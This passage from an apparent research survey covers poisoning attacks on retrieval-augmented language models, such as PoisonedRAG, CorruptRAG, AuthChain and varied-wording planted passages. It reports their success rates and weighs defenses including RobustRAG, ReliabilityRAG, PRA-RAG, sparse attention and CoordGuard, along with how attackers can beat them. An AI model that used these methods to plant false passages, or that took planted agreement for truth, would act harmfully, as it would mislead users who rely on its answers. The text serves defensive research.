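Questions that the reader still answers correctly after one planted passage are also likely to be harder to change, because the reader learned the answer in training or has a clear genuine passage. In one failed attack by Zou and colleagues, planted text credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton. The retrieved text also included a genuine passage that named William Chatterton Dix and dated the lyrics to 1865, and GPT-4 answered correctly. More planted passages will change some of these answers, but fewer correct answers remain to change. Kawada and Kellis found that successive messages have a diminishing effect,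 which would further reduce the gains from later passages.

The two studies disagree about how much the later passages add. With *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions, the second passage raised ASR by 28 points, and five passages raised it to 100 percent. One possible reason is that Zou and colleagues kept the total at five, so each extra planted passage replaced a genuine one until none remained. Their reader was also more accurate before the attack, answering 70 percent of the target questions correctly. A second or third planted passage can add more when the first often fails to change the answer. The studies also used different readers, passages and prompts, so neither explanation is certain.

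A majority therefore helps an attacker but is often unnecessary against an undefended reader. It matters more against a system that explicitly counts votes, since the voting defenses that Li and colleagues tested worked much better against one planted passage than against two or three.

### Attacks with a single passage

Some later attacks plant only one passage per question and make it more persuasive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that *PoisonedRAG* needs its passages to outnumber those that support the correct answer, and that planting so many takes more effort and is easier to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage that presents the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as the latest information. The attacker must know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

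With four GPT models as readers, the two versions of CorruptRAG reached an ASR of 84 to 98 percent across three question sets. A single black-box *PoisonedRAG* passage reached 52 to 83 percent in the same tests, so the objection overstates how much that attack depends on the number of poisoned passages. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added correct knowledge, ASR on Natural Questions stayed at 80 percent or slightly above for CorruptRAG, compared with 14 percent for *PoisonedRAG*. A passage that explains why the other sources are wrong can make their agreement look like a sign that they are all out of date.

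*One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes another attack of this kind, AuthChain, designed for questions that involve several linked facts. Its single document covers every element of the question and adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The average ASR across six readers was between 77.8 and 87.0 percent, depending on the question set. According to the paper, the obstacles a lone document must overcome include readers' preference for answers that appear in several documents and the reader's own memory. An attacker who can plant several passages can therefore use plainer ones, because corroboration and persuasive detail partly substitute for each other.

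### Copies and varied wording

The easiest way to plant several passages is to copy one. Lee and Kim tested whether varied wording works better. They call a set of passages that support the same false answer in different words a polymorphic Sybil group, after the forged identities in Douceur's attack on computer networks. They measure the overlap between two passages by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The copies averaged an overlap of 1.00, and the varied passages averaged 0.27.

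For each of 500 questions, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B a fixed mix of six planted passages, two passages that supported the true answer, and two fillers. They placed the passages directly in the context, so differences in retrieval could not affect the result. The table gives the percentage of questions with each outcome.

| Planted passages | Correct | Target | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
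| Six near-identical copies | 16.4 | 4.0 | 38.2 | 41.4 |
| Six varied passages | 19.2 | 22.8 | 30.8 | 27.2 |
| Difference, in points | +2.8 | +18.8 | −7.4 | −14.2 |

Varied passages produced the target answer more than five times as often as copies did. Copies were at least as effective at preventing correct answers, since the reader model answered slightly fewer questions correctly with them. An attacker who wants a particular false answer therefore benefits from varying the wording, but copies would be enough for one who only wants to make the system useless. All four differences are larger than chance would readily explain.

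It is less clear that wording alone causes the difference. Six copies of a poorly written passage all share its flaws, whereas six separate attempts will probably include some good ones. The language model that checked the passages rejected a group only if three or more passages supported the true answer and not the target, so a passage that supported neither could get through. The small model that wrote the passages also often strayed from its assigned answer. For about a third of the groups in an earlier pool, Lee and Kim had to change the recorded target to the answer the passages mostly promoted. Weak or misdirected copies might account for some of the 41.4 percent drift, which is surprisingly high for a reader with six passages that should all support one answer. The experiment also used only one reader.

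Other evidence on wording is mixed. In the newspaper experiment by Metales and colleagues, different wording made Gemini 2.5 Pro and phi4 more likely to accept a claim, but Llama 3.2 much less likely. Those reports were single sentences with nothing contradicting them, whereas Lee and Kim used passages of about 100 words and included true ones alongside them. An attacker can expect varied wording to help with many models, but not all.

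Varying the supposed evidence in planted passages may matter more than varying their wording. Li and colleagues tested three passages that supported the same false answer for incompatible reasons. For the Tarn Bridge, one passage might say that a flood destroyed the nearly finished bridge in 1931, and another that work began only in 1932. Both accounts support an opening in 1934, but they cannot both be true. ASR on exposed questions rose from 55.8 percent with ordinary planted passages to 67.8 percent with these, and it rose in all four runs. The reader apparently gave more weight to the agreement on the answer than to the contradictions, which would make a careful person less convinced.

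Varying the planted passages also defeats the simplest precaution, removing duplicates. When Zou and colleagues deleted every passage that exactly matched another, the attack success rate (ASR) did not change, because GPT-4 had written each planted passage separately.

Lee and Kim's main benchmark covers 2,982 questions and five readers, all attacked with varied passages. It includes both the fixed mix of ten passages and an ordinary attack, in which one of two retrievers has to rank the six planted passages in the top ten for them to be used. On average, about four of the six reached the top ten, short of a majority. Passages supporting the true answer reached the top ten for 90.2 percent of questions. The next table gives the outcomes for Qwen2.5-72B, in percent, with the better of the two retrievers.

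| Condition | Correct | Target | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted passages | 46.7 | 1.2 | 20.4 | 31.7 |
| Ordinary attack, about four planted of ten | 34.9 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| Fixed mix, six planted of ten | 18.9 | 21.2 | 36.0 | 23.8 |

The ordinary attack made this reader abstain less often, presumably because the planted passages offered a clear answer to questions on which it had previously abstained. With six planted passages and two good genuine ones, abstention more than doubled compared with the ordinary attack, while the target answer became only slightly more common. A larger planted majority can therefore lead to more refusals instead of more successful attacks, at least when the context still contains strong evidence for the correct answer. The context also changed in other ways, so the extra planted passages may not be the only cause.

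Lee and Kim's success rates of around 20 percent are far below the 97 percent reported in *PoisonedRAG*. Several differences between the experiments lower Lee and Kim's rates. Their scoring is stricter, their prompt includes an example in which the right response is "Unknown", and their fixed mix always includes two passages that support the truth. The quality of the planted passages seems to explain only a little of the gap. In a manual check of 100 groups, 76 met a strict standard of support for the target, and ASR for those groups was on average 3.6 points higher than for the full set. The success rate of coordinated poisoning depends on the reader, the prompt and the other passages in the context, so neither 20 nor 97 percent applies in general.

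### Retrieving more passages

One defense is to retrieve more passages (raise k), so that a fixed number of planted passages makes up a smaller part of the context. Zou and colleagues found that with five planted passages, the attack success rate stayed high while k was five or less and fell as k grew beyond that. But it was still 41 percent on HotpotQA at k = 50, when planted passages were about a tenth of the context. An attacker can also respond to a larger k by planting more passages.

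Li and colleagues found even less dilution. They planted three passages and varied k.

| k | Largest possible planted share | ASR on exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 54.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 15% | 51.7% |

The figure for k = 20 comes from a separate run, but the pattern is flat. This makes sense if lower-ranked passages rarely answer the question. Fifteen more passages that mention bridges in the same county make the context longer, but none of them gives 1931 as the answer. Comparing the number of planted passages with the number that give a competing answer is more informative than measuring their share of the whole context. Changing the number of planted passages also made little difference. With k = 5, ASR was 50.6 percent with two planted passages and 55.7 percent with five.

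Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, can also help the attacker. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, two readers and four ways of dividing documents into passages. Using a linear regression, they estimated that going from k = 2 to k = 3 raised the probability of retrieving a planted passage by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and going from 2 to 5 raised it by 9.2 points.

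These results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues. A larger k lets in planted passages that had narrowly missed the cut, but also more genuine ones. *PoisonedRAG* passages usually rank at the top, so nearly all of them are already in the context and a larger k only dilutes them. When planted passages rank lower, the added exposure can outweigh the dilution. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, the effect of k on ASR depended on the retriever and the question set. A larger k often raised ASR with plain keyword search, the most vulnerable of the three retrievers. Compared with keyword search, a retriever that used links between documents reduced ASR by an average of 14.3 points, and one that used embeddings reduced it by 7.3.

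The choice of reader had the largest average effect on ASR. ASR was 16.9 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B than with Llama 4 Scout, which abstained more often. How the researchers divided documents into passages made little difference.

### The same poison in two databases

Some systems search more than one database, and an attacker may be able to plant text in several of them. Pereira and colleagues compared a single poisoned database with two databases, one or both of them poisoned. On average, adding a clean second database lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 4.4 points and raised the share of correct answers by 6.0. Poisoning the second database as well raised ASR by 6.2 points and lowered the share of correct answers by 6.6.

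Taken together, these estimates show ASR only 1.8 points higher with two poisoned databases than with one, probably because the second database was a replica of the first. Copying the planted text into both doubled the number of false passages, but the genuine passages had doubled too, so the ratio of false to genuine passages hardly changed.

The clean database helped for the same reason. A replica contains no new observations, so it should add nothing to the case for the true answer, but it supplied more copies of genuine text. These pushed the planted passage down the ranking and gave the reader more passages supporting the true answer. An operator who mirrors a trusted database is using repetition as the attacker does, but in support of the truth. If the trusted database contains an error, mirroring it will make the error harder to correct.

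### Laboratory results and live systems

All of these attacks took place in laboratories, including the ones that Zou and colleagues describe as real-world applications. One of these applications was a chatbot that answered from 21 million Wikipedia passages. The researchers built it from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and added the planted passages directly. The black-box attack succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of questions, depending on the question set. This is good evidence that the attack works on a very large collection, but little evidence about whether Wikipedia's editors would have left the false text in place.

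Another test used an agent, a language model that writes its own search queries and can search several times before it answers. ASR was 72 percent on Natural Questions, 58 percent on HotpotQA and 52 percent on MS-MARCO, well below the rates for simple question answering. The agent's queries may differ from the question the attacker targeted, which might explain part of the drop.

A campaign against a public search engine would face further obstacles. The engine has to find the false pages, index them and rank them above established sites, and the pages have to stay online long enough to be retrieved. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest how much such steps can matter, since a single keyword search more than halved how often planted passages formed a majority.

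A live search engine did repeat the advice to put glue in pizza sauce, but the advice came from a single joke, not a coordinated campaign. The laboratory results show that planted agreement can change a language model's answer once the passages are in its context. They do not measure how often anyone has done this to a public service, so an attack success rate of 97 percent is not the chance that a real campaign would succeed.

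## Defenses that vote across passages

An undefended reader reads all its passages together, so one planted passage can decide the answer without being part of a majority. Voting defenses get several answers from separate passages or searches and compare them. If each passage has one vote, the attacker must plant enough passages to win the vote, and we can calculate that number.

### Searching again in different words

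*Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early defense of this kind, which relies on true facts appearing in many places. For example, if someone falsifies Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, a search for his birthplace returns false passages, but a differently worded search may find his mother's page, which still has the right answer.

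For each question, GPT-3 writes about ten new questions that should have the same answer. The system retrieves 100 passages for each. It trusts an answer if more than five distinct passages contain it. If the answer to the original question is trusted, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the trusted answers to the new questions.

To simulate an attack, Weller and colleagues took up to 100 Wikipedia articles per question and replaced the correct answer throughout with another name, date or number of the same type. They tested only questions that the readers had answered correctly before the attack. The largest gain was on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 13.8 to 33.2 percent even though all the original passages came from falsified articles. The gain on Natural Questions was up to 14 points. The recurrence test also did better than a plain majority vote over the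 reworded searches at every level of poisoning.

The defense is well suited to this attack because falsifying some articles leaves the others intact for a new search to find. Rewording the question is less effective at avoiding planted passages written to answer it, as the modest effect of rephrasing on *PoisonedRAG* suggests.

The recurrence test also counts passages regardless of their source, so six planted passages are enough to pass it. A common answer such as a year may pass because the same year appears in passages about something else. The true answer to an obscure question may fail, as 1931 would for the Tarn Bridge because only two passages support it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the method will work less well for subjects that appear less often in the collection.

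### One answer from each passage

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the passage does not help. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer generated from it.

The answers then have to be combined, which is difficult because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within an answer does not add to its count. If n passages gave an answer, a keyword survives if its count is at least

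min(0.2·n, 3),

with the settings for short answers. The reader then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passages.

If all ten passages answer, a keyword needs a count of two, so one planted passage cannot add a new keyword on its own. If only five answer, a count of one is enough. With the five passages on the Tarn Bridge, both 1931 and 1934 would survive, and the reader would have to choose between them without knowing their counts. The keyword version is therefore not strictly a majority vote, and it protects least when few passages answer the question.

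A second version of RobustRAG combines the answers while the reader is writing. For each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), the reader computes a set of probabilities from each passage separately. RobustRAG adds up the probabilities for each word and picks the word with the highest total. Since no probability can exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. For longer texts, RobustRAG can also require the top word to lead the second by a minimum amount. If the lead is smaller, it uses the word the reader would have chosen without any passages.

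Because these rules limit what a planted passage can do, Xiang and colleagues can certify the result for individual questions. They work out every answer that any set of m planted passages could produce, and certify the question only if all those answers are correct. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the planted passages. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, with ten passages from Google, one of them planted. The last two columns show results under the *PoisonedRAG* attack.

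| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 38 | 72 | 15 |
| RobustRAG, word by word | 62 | 37 | 56 | 11 |

The keyword version stopped most of the attacks here without lowering clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is much lower than its accuracy under attack because certification covers the worst passage anyone could write, and the passages in the *PoisonedRAG* attack are weaker than that. The scoring counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a certified response could still mention the false answer.

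RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an undefended reader. It is also poorly suited to questions that need facts from several passages, since no isolated answer has all the facts. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. Another option is to isolate small groups of passages rather than single passages. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss in clean accuracy in the last row but lowered certified accuracy, because one planted passage can spoil its whole group's answer.

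### The margin that a vote needs

The arithmetic is simplest for a plurality vote, in which each passage gives one answer and the most common answer wins. Let h be the number of honest passages that give the right answer, w the number of honest passages that give the target answer by mistake, and m the number of planted passages. At worst, every planted passage votes for the target. The right answer is then sure to win only if

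h > w + m.

Xiang and colleagues state the same condition differently, requiring the winner to lead the runner-up by more than m honest votes. The table applies this condition to five passages when no honest passage supports the target. The last column assumes that each honest passage independently gives the right answer 65 percent of the time and otherwise abstains.

| Planted passages | Honest passages | Right votes needed | Chance of a safe vote |
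|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 87% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | Impossible | 0% |

Each planted passage adds a vote for the target and pushes out an honest passage, so the second does much more damage to a vote than the first, the reverse of the pattern in undefended readers. Honest passages can also vote for the target by mistake. With one planted passage, one such mistake raises the number of right votes needed from two to three of the four honest passages.

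Retrieving more passages helps if the number of planted passages stays fixed. Suppose that m of the k retrieved passages are planted, half of the honest ones give the right answer, and none of the honest ones supports the attacker's target answer. The right answer then wins the vote if (k − m)/2 > m, or m < k/3, so the vote withstands one planted passage when k is 5, three when k is 10 and six when k is 20. However, lower-ranked passages are less likely to contain the answer. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy rose as k went from 2 to 20, but more slowly after 10. Certified accuracy was zero when five of ten passages were planted.

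### The largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with one answer per passage and drops the passages that yield "I don't know". A small language model trained to compare statements then checks every pair of answers, and two passages count as conflicting if it puts the probability of a contradiction above one half. The method then searches for the largest set of passages with no conflicts between them, known as a maximum independent set. The reader model answers from the full text of the passages in that set.

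If two sets are equally large, the method chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. Shen and colleagues give an example with five passages, two of them corrupted, in which the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie and the method keeps {1, 2, 3}. Checking every possible set takes milliseconds for up to about 20 passages, because 20 passages form only about a million sets.

ReliabilityRAG gives the reader whole passages, so it loses less detail than RobustRAG's keyword method. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which is corrupted and ranked either first or last. The Natural Questions results are percentages of correct answers, and a language model scores the generated biographies out of 100.

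| Defense | Natural Questions: clean | Rank 1 corrupted | Rank 10 corrupted | Biographies: clean | Rank 1 corrupted | Rank 10 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The corrupted passages in these tests contained injected instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims. ReliabilityRAG matched the undefended reader almost exactly on clean passages. It differed most from RobustRAG on the biographies, where keywords lose the most information.

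In the simplest case, the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and all honest passages are relevant and agree. The largest consistent set is then guaranteed to be exactly the honest passages if they are more than half of the total. With five passages, the guarantee holds with up to two planted ones, as it does for the plurality vote when all three honest votes are right.

Shen and colleagues' main theorem for an imperfect checker assumes that at most one passage in five is planted. It also limits how often the checker may report a false contradiction between honest answers or miss a real one between an honest answer and a planted one. Within those limits, the probability that a planted passage gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages, k, grows. For ten passages with two planted, the rate of false contradictions must be below 1/16 (about 6 percent),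 and near that limit the rate of missed ones must be below about 14 percent. The checker they used was right 91 percent of the time on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also penalise mistakes that would not matter here, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they give little confidence that the checker meets the theorem's limits. The theorem also applies only when k is "large enough", so it gives no definite probability for five or ten passages.

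When planted passages are the majority, the method works for the attacker. On the Tarn Bridge, the largest consistent set is the three passages that say 1934. The reader would receive only those three, whereas an undefended reader would at least see that two others say 1931. (If there really were two bridges, the same step would hide a valid answer.)

The preference for high ranks can also favor the attacker. Suppose that only the passages at ranks 1 and 2 were planted, and that the fourth passage gave no date. The vote would be tied at two each, and rank would settle it for 1934. Shen and colleagues defend the use of rank because search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues don't use rank because attackers can manipulate it. How far rank can be trusted depends on the retriever. A web search engine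 may take a site's reputation into account, but a retriever that compares embeddings uses only the text.

This matters even more in the version of ReliabilityRAG for large numbers of passages. It draws 20 samples of two passages each from the top 50, gets an answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each passage is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. In one test, this version still performed reasonably well with up to 40 percent of the passages corrupted, but the corrupted passages were the lowest-ranked ones. With these weights, the bottom 20 of 50 passages account for less than 4 percent of the draws. The top five account for 41 percent, so an attacker who controlled those five would have at least one passage in about 13 of the 20 samples.

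### Results with one, two and three planted passages

Li and colleagues tested voting with three planted passages per question competing for five places, a setting where voting should fail according to the margin. In their short-answer version, two answers either match or do not, so the largest consistent set is the largest group of matching answers. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG therefore gave the same answer to every question. The table gives ASR in percent by the number of planted passages that reached the reader. The figures for no defense come from their controlled test, so the comparison is approximate.

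| Planted passages in the top five | Voting | No defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 51.9 | 54.3 |
| 3 | 59.1 | 57.8 |

Voting cut the attack success rate by about half against one planted passage, barely helped against two, and did not help against three. All three planted passages reached the reader model for more than half of the exposed questions, so the overall attack success rate fell only from 57.6 to 51.2 percent.

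These results are consistent with the certificates of Xiang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues. No certificate covers three planted passages out of five. When two are planted, a certificate requires all three honest passages to give the right answer, which must have been rare in a test where the undefended reader was usually wrong even on clean passages. Two matching planted answers can outvote three honest passages that disagree with one another or do not answer the question.

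Three matching votes out of five always win, so the ASR of 59.1 percent in the last row means that for about four questions in ten, at least one of the three planted passages failed to produce a matching target answer when the reader saw it alone. An attacker who checked each passage beforehand, as Zou and colleagues did, would probably do better against a vote.

Voting also lowered clean accuracy from 32.8 to 21.6 percent, a much larger loss than in the tests of the full methods. The simplified version may explain part of this loss, because a plain vote counts the same answer in different words as different answers. Xiang and colleagues developed keyword counting to address this problem, and ReliabilityRAG's checker serves a similar purpose. The undefended reader can also combine partial evidence from several passages, which is impossible when each answer comes from a single passage. The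 11-point loss is therefore good evidence about plain voting on short answers, but weaker evidence about either full method.

The benefit of voting varied with the setting. When the planted passages had to be retrieved by a keyword search of the full collection, fewer appeared together, and voting reduced ASR from 51.3 to 41.7 percent. With the newer reader Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced ASR from 52.8 to 47.7 percent. On HotpotQA, where answers often depend on several passages, ASR was slightly higher with voting (75.1 percent) than without it (73.5 percent).

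### Voting on combinations of passages

Isolating passages requires the reader to answer many times. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings instead and uses the reader only once. It takes eight retrieved passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the embeddings in each group into a single vector, which is a point in space. It then selects the group with the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of all the groups. This group should be free of planted passages if most groups are and if those clean groups lie close together. Finally, it averages the embeddings of the group's three passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the average to the reader in place of the text.

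This works only if the clean groups are a majority. With K passages, ε of them planted, and groups of n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½·C(K, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. One planted passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is enough. Two leave only 20, which is too few, even though six of the eight passages are honest. Each planted passage contaminates every group it belongs to, so the condition is stricter than an ordinary majority. Among ten passages, groups of three tolerate one planted passage, while a plurality vote can withstand four if every honest vote is right.

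The table gives percentages for Mistral-7B under *PoisonedRAG*, with eight passages and a stated poisoning rate of 20 percent. In the third row, PRA-RAG chooses the group, but the reader model receives the text of that group's passages.

| Defense | Natural Questions: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR | HotpotQA: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
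| None | 61 | 26 | 46 | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67 | 66 | 9 | 57 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG, text | 57 | 47 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 11 |
| PRA-RAG, averaged | 60 | 62 | 1 | 49 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate, but with this reader RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was more accurate on all three question sets, scoring 49 percent on Natural Questions, for example, compared with 40 percent for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

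In the row for text, the reader still gave the target answer 9 to 11 percent of the time, which suggests that choosing a central group does not always exclude the planted passage. Averaging the embeddings then seems to blur much of what the planted passage states. It may also blur facts that the reader needs, which would fit the lower accuracy on HotpotQA.

The guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which planted passages can shift the averaged embedding, but does not certify that the answer is right. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under *PoisonedRAG* was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so this limit permits a large change in meaning. A passage that changes only the year the bridge opened might barely move the embedding.

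A poisoning rate of 20 percent is 1.6 passages out of eight, so the tests may have included questions with two planted passages, which the condition does not cover. The tests did not include questions where most of the passages were planted. If most were planted, the crowd of groups would tend to form around the attacker's passages, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale poisoning could defeat the method.

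### Keeping passages apart inside the reader

A defense can also separate passages without generating a separate answer from each. A language model builds an internal representation of each token, and a mechanism called attention lets each representation draw on those of earlier tokens, so a token in the fifth passage can draw on the four passages before it. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block attention between passages, while tokens in the question and the answer can still draw on every passage. This does not require retraining, but it does require control of the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

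The table gives percentages for Llama-8B on Natural Questions, with the planted passages placed directly in the context.

| Planted passages | Standard attention: accuracy | ASR | Sparse attention: accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33 | 41 | 37 | 17 |
| 2 of 5 | 25 | 52 | 23 | 39 |
| 1 of 10 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 10 |
| 2 of 10 | 27 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| 3 of 10 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 43 |

Sparse attention more than halved the attack success rate when one passage was planted. When more were planted, it reduced the rate by less and did not noticeably improve accuracy, so many of the blocked attacks still led to a wrong answer or no answer. These tests did not include a planted majority, and sparse attention offers no guarantee against one, because the answer still draws on all the passages and nothing limits the combined influence of those that agree.

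Dekel and colleagues argue that standard attention lets planted passages distort the representations of genuine ones. That cannot explain the results with one planted passage, because that passage came last and earlier passages cannot attend to later ones. In another test, on Natural Questions with five passages, sparse attention lowered the attack success rate by 14 to 18 points whether the planted passage came first, last or in a random position. Other possible explanations are that a planted passage is more persuasive when it can attend to the genuine ones, or that genuine passages interfere with one another.

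Blocking attention can lower accuracy when no documents are poisoned. On HotpotQA questions with only the relevant documents in the context, accuracy fell from 78 to 71 percent for Llama and by less for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with the block in place raised all three models above their accuracy with standard attention, and Llama reached 92 percent. But the models with standard attention were not fine-tuned, so part of that gain may come from training on HotpotQA.

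Dekel and colleagues also combined sparse attention with RAGDefender, a filter that uses similarities between passages to find and remove planted ones. With three of ten passages planted, the attack success rate was 43 percent with sparse attention alone, 20 percent with the filter alone and 14 percent with both. Accuracy was 20, 38 and 34 percent in the same order. Most of the protection therefore came from removing passages before they reached the reader model.

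## Filters that treat close agreement as a warning

Voting barely helps once the planted passages outnumber the honest ones that answer the question. Some defenses therefore treat close agreement as suspicious. Because planted passages have to match the question and support the same false answer, a successful attack tends to leave several passages in the context that are unusually similar to the question and to one another. A filter can look for such a group and delete it before the model answers, without knowing which answer is true.

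### CoordGuard, step by step

Li and colleagues built CoordGuard, a filter of this kind. It needs no training and uses only embeddings of the question and the retrieved passages. These embeddings can come from a different model than the retriever's. In the Tarn Bridge example, passages 1, 2 and 4 are the planted ones that give the year as 1934, passage 3 is the archive entry, and passage 5 is the newspaper article. Suppose the similarities of passages 1 to 5 to the question are 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.74, respectively.

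CoordGuard first takes the similarity S of each pair of passages and weights it by relevance:

W(i, j) = S(i, j) · min(s(i), s(j)),

where s is a passage's similarity to the question. Because the formula uses the smaller of the two relevance values, a pair scores high only if both passages are relevant.

On some questions all the passages resemble one another, so the next step compares each pair with the other pairs for the same question:

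Z(i, j) = (W(i, j) − median of W) / MAD of W.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the pairs' similarities from their median. With the invented similarities in the table, the median is 0.604 and the MAD is 0.045.

| Pair | Similarity | Weighted by relevance | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both planted) | 0.92 | 0.764 | 3.52 |
| 2 and 4 (both planted) | 0.91 | 0.701 | 2.13 |
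| 1 and 4 (both planted) | 0.90 | 0.693 | 1.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.624 | 0.44 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.77 | 0.616 | 0.26 |
| 3 and 5 (both honest) | 0.80 | 0.592 | −0.26 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.76 | 0.585 | −0.42 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.76 | 0.562 | −0.92 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.555 | −1.08 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.74 | 0.548 | −1.25 |

CoordGuard then links every pair of passages with a normalized value above 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through other passages, form a group. In this example, the three planted passages form the only group.

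Each group C of n passages receives a score,

Φ(C) = D · R · ln(1 + n),

where D is the average similarity within the group and R is the group's average similarity to the question. For the planted group, D is 0.91, R is 0.82 and n is 3, so the score is about 1.03. If there are several groups, only the one with the highest score is a candidate for removal.

In one mode, CoordGuard always removes that group. In the other, it removes the group only if the score exceeds a threshold set using unpoisoned questions, such as the score that 80 percent of them stay below. A threshold of 0.95 would remove the planted passages and leave the reader with only the two passages that say 1931, while a threshold of 1.10 would keep all five.

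### What removal gains and costs

The table gives results in percent for the Natural Questions test with three planted passages and a Qwen reader. The name in brackets is the embedding model that CoordGuard used. ASR is for exposed questions.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 15.8 | 57.6 |
| CoordGuard, always removing (e5) | 19.2 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
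| CoordGuard, always removing (Contriever) | 25.4 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| CoordGuard, 80 percent threshold (Contriever) | 31.5 | 21.2 | 33.1 |

With e5, always removing a group prevented most of the target answers but lost about four in ten of the correct answers on clean passages. The threshold nearly eliminated that loss but let through about twice as many attacks. It still did much better than voting, which left the attack success rate at 51.2 percent.

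These filters prevent the attacker's target answer far more often than they restore the correct one. With e5, always removing a group lowers accuracy by 13.6 points on clean questions and raises it by 4.2 points on poisoned ones, so it improves average accuracy only if more than three-quarters of questions are poisoned. The threshold version improves average accuracy if more than about 19 percent are poisoned. Always removing a group makes sense mainly where the attacker's answer would do much more harm than another wrong answer.

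CoordGuard's protection depends on which passages it deletes, not just how many. On questions where a group formed, it reduced ASR to 13.8 percent. Deleting the same number of passages at random left ASR at 46.9 percent, and deleting the least relevant ones left it at 57.1 percent. Choosing the group by relevance alone worked slightly better than using the full score, at 12.8 percent, so linking passages matters more than the exact scoring formula.

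In the mode that always removes a group, CoordGuard deleted at least one passage on 92 percent of attacked questions and 90 percent of honest ones. On average, it deleted about half of the five passages. The normalization makes deletion almost inevitable. Five passages form ten pairs, and by the definition of the MAD, five of those pairs normally lie more than one MAD from the median, so at least one link forms unless all five are below it. The filter finds the closest relevant group for each question, even if that group is not unusually close by any wider standard.

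### Lone passages, lost evidence and new wrong answers

A lone planted passage has no other planted passage to link to. If passage 1 were the only planted one, the honest passages might link to one another instead, and CoordGuard would delete them and keep the false one. In the controlled test that varied only the number of planted passages, ASR with CoordGuard was 21.3 percent for one, 6.7 percent for two and 8.1 percent for three. The rate for one is less than half the undefended rate, so CoordGuard does sometimes remove a lone planted passage, probably because on some questions it resembles the honest passages enough to be grouped with them.

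Removing a group does the most damage when the group holds all the evidence for the right answer. Suppose nobody has poisoned the collection, only the archive and the newspaper date the Tarn Bridge, and the other three passages describe different bridges nearby. The archive and the newspaper are then the most relevant passages and probably the most similar pair, so CoordGuard would delete both and the reader would have no date.

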